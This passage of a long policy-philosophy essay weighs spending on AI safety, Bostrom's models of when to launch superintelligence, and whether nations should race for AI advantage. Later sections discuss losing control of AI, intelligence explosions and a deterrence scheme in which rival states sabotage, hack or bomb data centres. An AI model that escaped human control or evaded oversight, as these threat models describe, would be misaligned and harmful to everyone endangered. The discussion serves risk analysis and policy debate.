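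Jones's $100,000 figure holds despite this problem, as does the conclusion that a rich country should pay a lot for a real reduction in risk. But the cost of such a reduction is still unclear. In Jones's baseline, eliminating a quarter of the total risk takes an entire year's GDP, with no inexpensive reductions early on. Shulman and Thornley assume that their package costs about $1,200 per American and cuts each person's risk of death by 0.055 percentage points, which makes it more than ten times as effective per dollar as the first spending in Jones's baseline. Their package also covers other dangers, but the contrast shows how much depends on the effectiveness of spending, which neither paper measures.

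### Can a government act on such poor estimates?

Nobody has a reliable probability for an event that has never happened. Ord's 10% is a personal judgement, and expert estimates vary widely. Spreading the risk evenly over the century is also a guess. Shulman and Thornley reply that their argument doesn't require accurate estimates, only a risk high enough to justify the spending.

The $10 billion for AI shows how far that reply holds. The money has to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. If the risk from AI this decade is 1%, the spending must remove about 1/650 of it. If the risk is 0.01%, it must remove about 15%, which is a demanding target. If the risk is one in a million, the spending falls short even if it eliminates the risk entirely. So poor estimates don't undermine the case for a modest budget unless a government has good reason to think the danger is extremely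 small, and the disagreement among experts makes such confidence hard to justify.

### Would the money make anyone safer?

The stronger objection is that money for AI safety may pay for research that never affects how companies build their systems, and that a testing centre protects people only if someone acts on its results. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which worried critics who wanted its findings to stay independent.

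A larger budget wouldn't necessarily fix this. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. The plans include testing systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, which could plausibly save lives. They also include speeding up American AI and its "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", which might make a catastrophe more likely. A cost-benefit analysis of the whole $28 million would have to subtract the second effect from the first.

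Doubts about effectiveness count against spending several per cent of GDP straight away, but much less against spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars and checking what that achieves. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte, the congressman behind a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year, believes it will eventually need closer to $100 million. At the value the transport department places on a life, even $100 million a year would be worth spending if it prevented about seven expected deaths a year.

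### Why not let other countries pay?

A safer AI system protects foreigners as well as citizens, so every government has some reason to wait for another to act. This is a poor excuse for a large, rich country. If Shulman and Thornley's package is worth $646 billion to Americans and costs $400 billion, the US government leaves its own citizens worse off if it refuses to pay because other countries would also benefit.

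On the same figures, a country as rich as the United States would need about 200 million people to justify buying the package alone. Smaller countries could justify only a share of it, or cheaper measures. Cooperation also makes more ambitious projects worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a coalition.

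Governments don't always limit their spending as this reasoning predicts. Britain's counterpart to the American centre has about eight times the budget, or roughly 40 times as much per citizen. But neither country can fully protect its people, because a company outside its jurisdiction might build the system that causes the catastrophe.

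## Do duties to living relatives favour building advanced AI sooner?

Many families include someone with a disease that doctors can't cure, and advanced AI might help to find a cure in time. The arguments so far have left this out, counting only the people whom AI might kill. If people owe their relatives protection from an AI catastrophe, they plausibly owe them protection from cancer and dementia too. Slowing AI down to make it safer could then protect someone's healthy son but delay a cure that their dying grandfather needs.

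### Delay has victims too

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lost his father to a rare illness in 2006. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that within four years a new treatment turned the illness from 50% fatal to 95% curable. Amodei had already left theoretical physics for biology after his father's death, and he later turned to AI because the problems of biology seemed "beyond human scale". He supports regulating AI, but *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that he gets angry when people call him a "doomer" who wants to slow it down.

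An earlier treatment would have raised his father's chance of survival by about 45 percentage points. Very few precautions people take for their families do nearly as much good. But faster AI development might endanger everyone, unlike faster research on his father's illness, which would have put nobody at risk.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) weighs these two dangers against each other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for arguing that extinction matters because of the vast number of people who might live in the far future. Here he considers only people who are already alive, and asks when launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be best for them. The basic idea appears in his 2014 book on the subject. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on part of that book, summarises the reasoning that people alive today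 are likely to die within a century and advanced technology might save them.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. Preventing every death is a generous assumption about medicine. Most people who die in a given year are also old, so the average victim of extinction would lose more years of life than they do.

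### Bostrom's surgery comparison

Bostrom compares humanity's choice about whether to build superintelligence with that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She might die during surgery, but without it she has only months to live. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who refuses to play is safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of something else.

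His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone's annual risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a chance *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

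The general rule is that launching now is better than never launching if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀),

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good life is before and after it. The acceptable risk rises if superintelligence makes life longer or better.

The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a modest case in which superintelligence doesn't stop ageing and people live for 60 more years instead of 40, which lowers the threshold to 33%. It rises to 67% if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, and to 93% if it is ten times as good.

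Even 33% is well above the median answers of 5% to 10% in AI Impacts' recent surveys of researchers. So if the choice were between now and never, and AI would add 20 years to people's lives, most people alive today would have reason to want superintelligence now. But it could also be built later, when it may be safer, just as a patient can sometimes wait for a better surgeon.

### How long should the patient wait?

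Bostrom next supposes that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die while they wait. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by two percentage points. But the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have had an 80% chance of going well. Waiting therefore also loses them about two points, so they gain little by waiting long. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year lowers it by five points, and waiting is clearly better.

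The table shows the best delay in several versions of the model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, all with the risk falling by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
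| Same, and life after launch is twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Same, and extra years have diminishing value | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting usually favours waiting. The centuries of life that superintelligence might add are mostly far in the future, so discounting reduces their value, while the risk of dying at launch is near and keeps almost all its weight. For example, if safety improves slowly, with a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero without discounting and 29 years with it. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can favour an earlier launch, because it also gives less weight to those better years the longer they are delayed.

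The last row takes into account that most people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Parents might be even less willing to accept that gamble for a child.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon makes the launch safe, and slow progress means people die during the delay while the risk barely falls. Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after researchers have a working system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't think the models alone support any particular policy, because a badly designed pause might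 push development into secret projects or become permanent.

The pause is the part of this policy most likely to fail. Bostrom himself says the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead of its competitors, so it could not stop for long without losing its lead. A family that supports faster development because it expects a pause afterwards may not get that pause.

### Longer lives and richer lives

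AI might also make people much richer, but wealth is a weaker reason to accept a risk of death. Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, considers a planner who decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value quickly, comfortable people gain little from more growth while still risking their lives, so the planner should stop early.

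Jones then assumes that AI also reduces mortality, which makes the total risk worth accepting much larger. Extra years of life keep most of their value when people are rich, unlike a second car or a bigger kitchen. Someone who has 40 years left, would gain another 40 and values each year equally would break even at a 50% risk of immediate death, however little she cares about money.

The same difference matters within a family. A daughter may reasonably reject even a small risk to her relatives if they would gain only a higher income. If her father has a fatal disease, the hope of a cure is a much better reason to accept the risk, at least for his sake.

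### Parents and children need different dates

Bostrom briefly discusses families under the heading "other-focused prudential concerns". An old man might want superintelligence soon for his own sake but prefer a later launch for the sake of his grandchildren, who have time to wait. Young people who could wait might want it sooner for the sake of their parents and grandparents. Bostrom thinks these concerns could roughly cancel out across the population. If society gives extra weight to the old because they are worse off, he expects a slight shift towards later dates, since the people they care about are mostly younger.

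Even if this is right for the population, special obligations don't average out across people. The only child of a sick widower and an orphan with three children of her own have different duties, and neither can meet her own by pointing to the other's.

In an invented family without advanced AI, Ruth's father has 9 years left, Ruth has 40 and her son Sam has 75. A successful launch would add 20 years to each life, and a failed one would kill all three immediately. If the alternative is never building superintelligence, a launch increases her father's expected remaining years as long as the risk of failure is below 69%, since 20 of his 29 possible years would come from AI. For Sam, the risk must be below 21%, because he would be risking 75 years to gain 20.

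The option of waiting widens this gap. In Bostrom's model, launching immediately is best only if the starting risk is no higher than

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

where *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105. Applying the formula to each member of the family gives these results:

| Person | Years left without AI | Break-even risk if the alternative is never | Highest risk at which launching now is best | Best delay if the risk starts at 10% |
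|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's father | 9 | 69% | 35% | None |
| Ruth | 40 | 33% | 6.4% | 4.2 years |
| Sam | 75 | 21% | 2.4% | 13.7 years |

At a starting risk of 10%, all three would be better off with superintelligence now than never, but their preferred dates are far apart. By Sam's preferred date, the risk would have fallen to 2.4%, but his grandfather would have only a 22% chance of being alive.

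A year's delay would shorten Ruth's father's life by about 1.5 years in expectation and lengthen Sam's by about 0.8. If Ruth counts a year of each relative's life equally, she would need two children like Sam to justify the delay, and then only barely. The model understates how much children would gain from a delay, because it treats everyone's yearly risk of death as constant. It gives Sam a 1.3% chance of dying next year, which is higher than an American five-year-old's chance of dying in the next twenty years. With a realistic risk, Sam would gain about one year instead of 0.8.

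This example shows a weakness in the surgery comparison, in which a single patient takes the risk and gets the benefit. Ruth's family is more like two patients who need the same operation and must have it on the same day. Her father can't survive long without it, but Sam could safely wait fourteen years for a much better surgeon.

### Does Ruth owe more to her father or to her son?

On some accounts of special obligations, Sam has the stronger claim because Ruth chose to become a parent and caused Sam to exist, but she didn't choose her father. But if obligations come from the value of a relationship, her father's claim could be just as strong.

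Ruth might also think her father has already had a full life. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, on which living much beyond 70 adds little, and agrees that it would favour a considerably later launch. But he rejects it, arguing that extra years in old age may seem less valuable only because they so often bring illness and loneliness. Ruth's father may still want more time. Bostrom cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health.

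She also shouldn't assume that her father wants to live longer whatever the risk to Sam. Many grandparents would refuse a treatment that put a grandchild in serious danger. If he is one of them, she doesn't serve him by supporting a faster launch, even if it would extend his expected life. Wishes like his make the conflict less common than it appears from the table, though it remains for families whose older members feel differently.

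In any case, Ruth can do very little to change the launch date. Bringing it forward by one second would raise her father's chance of living to see the launch by about 3.5 in a billion. The invented $5,000 gift to AI safety lowered each child's risk by a similar amount, five in a billion. If a reason that small doesn't oblige parents to fund AI safety, it doesn't oblige adult children to speed up AI either. Like the parental argument, the case for speed applies mainly to people with unusual influence, such as Amodei.

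### Would the cures come in time?

Ruth's father benefits only if superintelligence leads to a treatment while he is still alive. Bostrom's main models assume that mortality falls as soon as the launch succeeds. But he says the less advanced systems that might come just before superintelligence probably wouldn't reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach people around the world. Superintelligence might shorten the trials, but it can't easily remove the need to see how a drug affects patients over several years.

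If the treatment arrived ten years after the launch, the break-even risk against never building would fall from 69% to 42% for Ruth's father, but only from 21% to 19% for Sam. The people who need a cure most urgently are the most likely to die before it arrives. If superintelligence had only a one in ten chance of adding 20 years, the break-even risks for an immediate cure would be 18% for Ruth's father and 2.6% for Sam.

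There may also be safer ways to help him. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked why the main models leave out progress in biotechnology over the next few decades. Bostrom does test what happens if death rates fall sharply before the launch, and finds that people with a low discount rate should then be willing to wait much longer, but he doesn't estimate how likely this is. Replying to someone who recommended cryonics (freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later), he said that progress in longevity medicine would be an even better reason to wait, but that it has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

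That reply weakens the case for rushing to superintelligence. If specialised AI can help researchers develop treatments, Ruth can support it for her father's sake with much less danger to Sam. Her duty is to help her father get well, and superintelligence is only one possible means. It would be the best means only if safer research were too slow to save him and superintelligence were fast enough. Because he has nine years left, both conditions would hold only in a narrow range of cases.

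Another commenter argued that Bostrom ignores outcomes worse than death, such as a world in which a few powerful people use AI to dominate everyone else forever. When someone replied that the powerful would have no economic need for servants once machines could do everything better, the commenter answered that people also enjoy dominating others. If such a world is possible, Sam has more to fear from it than his grandfather, because he would probably live in it for longer. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, in which case people could accept a higher chance of misalignment than his figures for extinction suggest.

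### Do people want more than extra years?

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts little besides how long and how well people live. In *Full speed ahead!*, he expects that ordinary people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question was mad rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

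A LessWrong commenter similarly objected that people alive today want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours building advanced AI later, that concern for parents favours building it sooner, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He left the wish for the world not to end to a separate analysis.

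Two other commenters disagreed about how strong that wish is. One said that concern for the future of humanity is widespread and strong, if not very coherent, and that by Bostrom's reasoning every earlier generation should have gambled its descendants on a tiny chance of immortality. The other replied that people mostly care about themselves, their families and their friends. He cited falling birth rates and Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad unless prompted to think about the future.

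Bostrom's models leave out something important to families, whether or not his critics win that argument. Ruth wants Sam to grow up, fall in love and perhaps have children, and she doesn't regard 20 more years for her father as interchangeable with 20 of Sam's. She can hold this view without caring about people who will live in the year 3000. It gives her a further reason to protect Sam, though she may also want her father to see him grow up.

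Häggström also suspects that Bostrom wants to write memorable lines in favour of speed and still be able to tell critics who call the paper reckless that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom told the LessWrong commenters that he wouldn't endorse that view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position. He also accepted that people might misuse the paper as an informal argument for acceleration. His disclaimer is fair, since philosophers often work out the consequences of views they don't hold. But it means that nobody can cite his 97% as the risk he thinks humanity should accept.

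### Who has to agree?

A surgeon needs the patient's consent, and Häggström complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches it.

In reply to a related objection, Bostrom said that his models could help a patient make an informed choice. He also expects people to decide about superintelligence without a fully legitimate process, but thinks it is still useful to know which outcomes would benefit whom. This answers the complaint that his analysis puts a planner in charge, but it doesn't show that anyone would be permitted to launch superintelligence.

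Supporters of speed can add that dying people haven't consented to a delay. If a majority voted to wait ten years, Ruth's father would probably lose his only chance of a cure because of a decision he opposed. But a delay still seems different from a launch, because a delay would leave him with a disease he already has, while a launch would expose healthy people to a new danger that someone else had created. Most people think putting someone in danger requires a stronger justification than leaving them without help.

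Young children can't consent to either course, so their parents must decide for them. A parent may agree to a dangerous operation on her son if it is in his interests, but not because it would help his grandfather. In the invented family, launching now is worse for Sam than waiting until the risk has fallen to 2.4%, so Ruth couldn't honestly accept a 10% risk on his behalf, though she could accept it on her father's behalf if he asked her to.

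## Do duties to compatriots favour racing for national advantage?

Governments can have their own reason to hurry. A minister owes her citizens protection from foreign powers as well as from dangerous technology. If she believes that advanced AI will let one country dominate all the others, she may fear a rival's success more than an accident at home. Many American politicians and technology executives think this way about China. They want the United States to race, which means developing AI mainly to reach the most advanced systems first and accepting some loss of safety.

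### From protection to racing

Five premises lead from a government's duty to its citizens towards racing:

1. AI that can do almost any mental work as well as people is only years away.
2. The first country to control it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.
3. A rival with that advantage would endanger our citizens.
4. The rival will build such AI whatever we do.
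5. A government must protect its own citizens.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find in *Against racing to AGI* that most calls to race rest on assumptions much like the first four premises. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every field of thought.) They treat racing as a question of national self-interest, while the fifth premise makes it a question of duty.

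A state's duty to protect its citizens can differ from its self-interest. The state might gain markets, territory and prestige by dominating the world, but the duty gives it no reason to seek these if doing so endangers its citizens. A stalemate in which no country can dominate would fulfil the duty as well as victory would.

There is also an impartial argument for racing, which is that a democratic winner would treat the world better than an authoritarian one. If that is true, a Brazilian has a reason to hope that the United States wins. Her duties to compatriots give her such a reason only if an American win would make Brazilians in particular safer. Duties to compatriots also give Chinese officials a reason to race against the Americans.

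Even if all five premises are true, racing could still be wrong. A father's duty to protect his daughter from burglars doesn't imply that he should keep a loaded gun beside her bed. Duties to compatriots favour racing only if racing also makes citizens safer than the alternatives would, and most of the dispute is about whether it does.

### The American case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a detailed and reportedly influential case for racing in Situational Awareness (2024). He expects superintelligence to act as billions of automated scientists, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks in a 100-hour ground war, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than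 3,000 tanks.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons. Better sensors might find its submarines, and swarms of tiny drones might disable its missiles.

American officials have reached similar conclusions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advised Congress in 2024 to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. They also quote the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. Companies have used the same reasoning for narrower ends. OpenAI argued that rules on its use of copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China.

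Vice President JD Vance comes closest to the language of special obligations. He spoke of a "very sacred obligation" to promote the common good of his own country in an interview with Douthat (2025), *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. He was defending his views on immigration, but the same duty would apply to AI. He later asked what would happen if the United States paused AI development and China did not. The Blaze's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports his view that the United States is ahead and that dominance in AI is critical for military defence.

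Aschenbrenner mixes partial and impartial reasons. He credits American power with keeping "our" peace and freedom, but he worries mainly about whether democracy will survive anywhere. Someone could share that worry without caring more about Americans than about other people.

### Domination or death

Racing may reduce a country's risk of being dominated by a rival but increase its risk from AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that racing lowers the chance of domination from 20% to 10% and raises the chance of AI killing everyone from 5% to 8%. Each citizen's risk of domination then falls by ten percentage points while her risk of death rises by three, so racing improves her prospects only if life under the rival would be more than three-tenths as bad for her as death.

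Changing the figures changes how bad domination would have to be:

| Fall in the risk of domination | Rise in the risk of death | Racing helps her only if domination is more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 point | A tenth as bad as death |
| 10 points | 3 points | Three-tenths as bad as death |
| 10 points | 10 points | As bad as death |
| 2 points | 3 points | One and a half times as bad as death |

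In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that an attitude like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI. They contrast this with the first atomic test, which scientists worried might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that at three in a million. For today's 340 million Americans, that limit would allow about 1,000 expected deaths, while a 10% risk of extinction means 34 million.

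People can more easily choose death over domination for themselves than for their children. Most parents would probably rather their daughter grew up under a dictator than died in childhood. Aschenbrenner could reply that this dictatorship might never end, because robot soldiers and police who obeyed one leader perfectly would remove the threat of coups and revolts. That would make domination worse for the daughter, and her own children would live under it too.

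But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. If it did, winning the race would protect Americans from China without securing their freedom.

### Would a lead be decisive, and would it last?

Racing would be pointless if AGI were fifty years away. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which Rendall and colleagues cite, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade. The premise that AGI could arrive soon is therefore credible enough for a government to plan around, though far from certain.

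A decisive advantage is more doubtful. The Gulf War coalition was decades ahead of Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. They add that military strength depends largely on having many weapons, such as drones, and that slow progress in robotics could delay production. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from an opponent with superintelligence.

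Getting far enough ahead may also be hard. A lagging company can train its model on the answers of a better one, and a state can steal the better model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only the top level would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three.

Aschenbrenner agrees about the danger of theft. In 2024 he thought American companies were well ahead, and that within a few years their better algorithms could give them as much of an advantage as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. But he thought China could easily steal those algorithms and build power plants much faster than the United States. He therefore wanted the companies to tighten their security at once. Until they do, faster American progress may also mean faster Chinese progress, and racing will do little to prevent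 domination.

His best reply is that AI might start to improve itself so quickly, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion, that a lead of a few months would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages may already be visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies, although nobody knows whether progress will keep accelerating or level off. But an intelligence explosion would also make it harder for people to keep control of AI, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, and a government can't dominate its rivals with AI it doesn't control.

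### Is China trying to build superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner predicted that China's leaders would make an extraordinary effort once they saw what AI could do for national power. He didn't claim that China was already racing, and he admitted that he didn't know its leaders' intentions. The argument for racing depends on his prediction holding even if the United States shows restraint.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, conclude that China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story that China is racing to get there almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and fear of China can help them resist regulation.

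Other specialists broadly agree. In *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Douthat (2026) that the contest is hard to call a race because China and the United States have very different goals, with Americans the ones focused on AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that China wanted to help set global rules for AI.

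Official statements are weak evidence, since a government racing in secret might also call for global rules. Behaviour is harder to fake. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers had released many leading models for anyone to download. They thought this would be unlikely in a real race. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

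The evidence has limits. The two papers against racing share two authors and rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh, so they don't independently confirm each other. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. But a very large project would be hard to keep secret. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot an American Manhattan Project for AI, and the same should be true of a Chinese one.

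It is harder to establish what China would do if the United States slowed down. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin told Lindsay that one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries is the belief that China would carry on and win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue more cautiously that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely, by convincing Chinese leaders that they had to compete to avoid domination. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. Good intelligence that China was committed to racing would therefore make the case for an American race much stronger.

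### How racing could make citizens less safe

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing would expose a country to defeat, war and loss of control over AI. The country that starts a race may lose it. If the United States provoked China into a race that China would otherwise have avoided, it could create the danger it meant to protect its citizens from.

War could result from fear or misjudgement. Governments can count an enemy's planes and missiles but can't easily measure its AI, so both sides might expect to win. Racing could also encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and competition over AI could make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

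A country might also attack to stop its rival from finishing first. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either China or the United States would start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, particularly if leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think leaders might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way in the rival country. Aschenbrenner also expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, at least early on. The more decisive the advantage looks, the stronger both the argument for racing and the rival's reason to attack before the race is over.

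Racing could make losing control more likely by leaving less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it for safety research, before a more powerful one replaced it. Supporters of racing can reply, much as Bostrom does, that safety research goes faster with powerful systems to study, so slower development would also delay safety research.

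That reply is reasonable about research. But a test that detects dangerous behaviour protects people only if the developer is willing to stop when a system fails it, and a developer in a race has a strong reason to continue. Some protection also comes from laws, treaties and public debate, which better AI can't speed up much. A government that had solved every technical problem of control would still have to prevent people from misusing AI and persuade the losing country not to attack.

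These are good reasons to think that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, but neither paper estimates by how much. That matters because if racing cut the risk of domination by ten percentage points and raised the risk of death by only one, many citizens would reasonably want their government to race.

### Would the leader slow down?

Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of losing control of AI is itself a reason for the United States to get ahead. With a lead of two years, it could stop for six months at the most dangerous stage to make its systems safer, whereas a two-month lead would leave no time to stop. Once it was certain to win, it could offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in Chinese affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for safety rules.

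This is an argument for having a lead and being willing to use up part of it. Rendall and colleagues object that it assumes China wouldn't attack before the Americans reached superintelligence. It also assumes that American leaders would choose to use their lead for safety. The leading company's closest competitors may also be American, in which case a two-year lead over China would give it time to stop only if the government could make those competitors stop too.

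The debate in September 2026 gave some indication of what American leaders would do. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had previously argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states. That month, he called for a more controlled pace in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally.

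President Trump rejected the idea within days and said that a smart president was all the country needed to rein in AI. Rendall and colleagues quote him as declaring "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. On Aschenbrenner's reasoning, a country with a comfortable lead has room to slow down. Trump refused to slow down even though he claimed to be ahead, which supports the suspicion that a president might never use such a lead for safety.

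Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also appealed to national advantage that August, stressing the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". His company would benefit commercially from such a policy, which is a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain, though it doesn't make him wrong.

Amodei can consistently want democracies to reach AGI first and want every country to approach it more slowly, because the United States would keep its lead if China slowed down too. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether rivals can make an agreement that each could verify. Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, because either side could gain so much by cheating.

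### Keeping ahead without racing

A government can avoid falling behind without racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't count ordinary competition in AI as racing. The United States could use AI in its hospitals, factories and armed forces, protect its companies from theft and limit exports of advanced chips without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. If no available form of AI allowed one country to dominate the others, a country that fell behind could catch up later.

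This policy would serve citizens well if China is mainly interested in everyday uses of AI. But the same chips, researchers and models can also be used to pursue superintelligence, so Chinese officials might see an American programme for better military AI as the first stage of a bid for superintelligence, and respond by racing.

A country can also protect its own people by making its rival's AI safer. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods of controlling AI for the same reason. If a Chinese system escaped human control, it could kill Americans as well as Chinese people, so an American official could share a safety method purely out of loyalty to her compatriots. She might still hold back methods that would also make Chinese weapons more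 effective.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a tougher strategy with three parts. Governments would stay competitive, for example by making advanced chips at home. They would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking chips, guarding the most powerful models and building in safeguards against misuse. They would also deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that tried to build superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would begin with spying and secret interference, such as corrupting the data used to train a model. If that failed, they could openly attack the computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Burying a data centre would give it some protection, but construction would take three to five times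 as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI partly because they expect China would sabotage it.

In one respect, deterrence fits a duty to protect citizens better than racing does. It guards them against a rival's superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control it, and does not require their own government to win the race. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that fewer people would die in an attack.

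The threat of sabotage might not work for long. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, which would leave saboteurs without an obvious target. If developers learned to keep out hackers and spies before then, only missiles would remain. A government might then bomb the wrong building in a country with nuclear weapons, or find that the other side had not understood its warning.

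Hendrycks and colleagues hope countries will use the standoff to develop inspections that show whether a project is dangerous, and don't intend it to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war, but deterrence would at least give researchers more time to make AI safe.

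## What happens when every nation puts its own people first?

Chinese officials owe their citizens protection just as American officials do. If both governments try to meet that duty by racing to develop AI, people in both countries may be less safe than if neither had raced, even if no official made a mistake or acted selfishly. Using parents as his main example, Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that cases like this reveal a fault in ordinary partiality.

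Maria and Tom are strangers who can't communicate, and each has one child. Each child faces a lesser harm and a greater one. Each parent can save either their own child from the lesser harm or the other parent's child from the greater harm.

| | Tom helps his own child | Tom helps Maria's child |
|---|---|---|
| Maria helps her own child | Both children suffer the greater harm | Maria's child suffers neither harm, Tom's suffers both |
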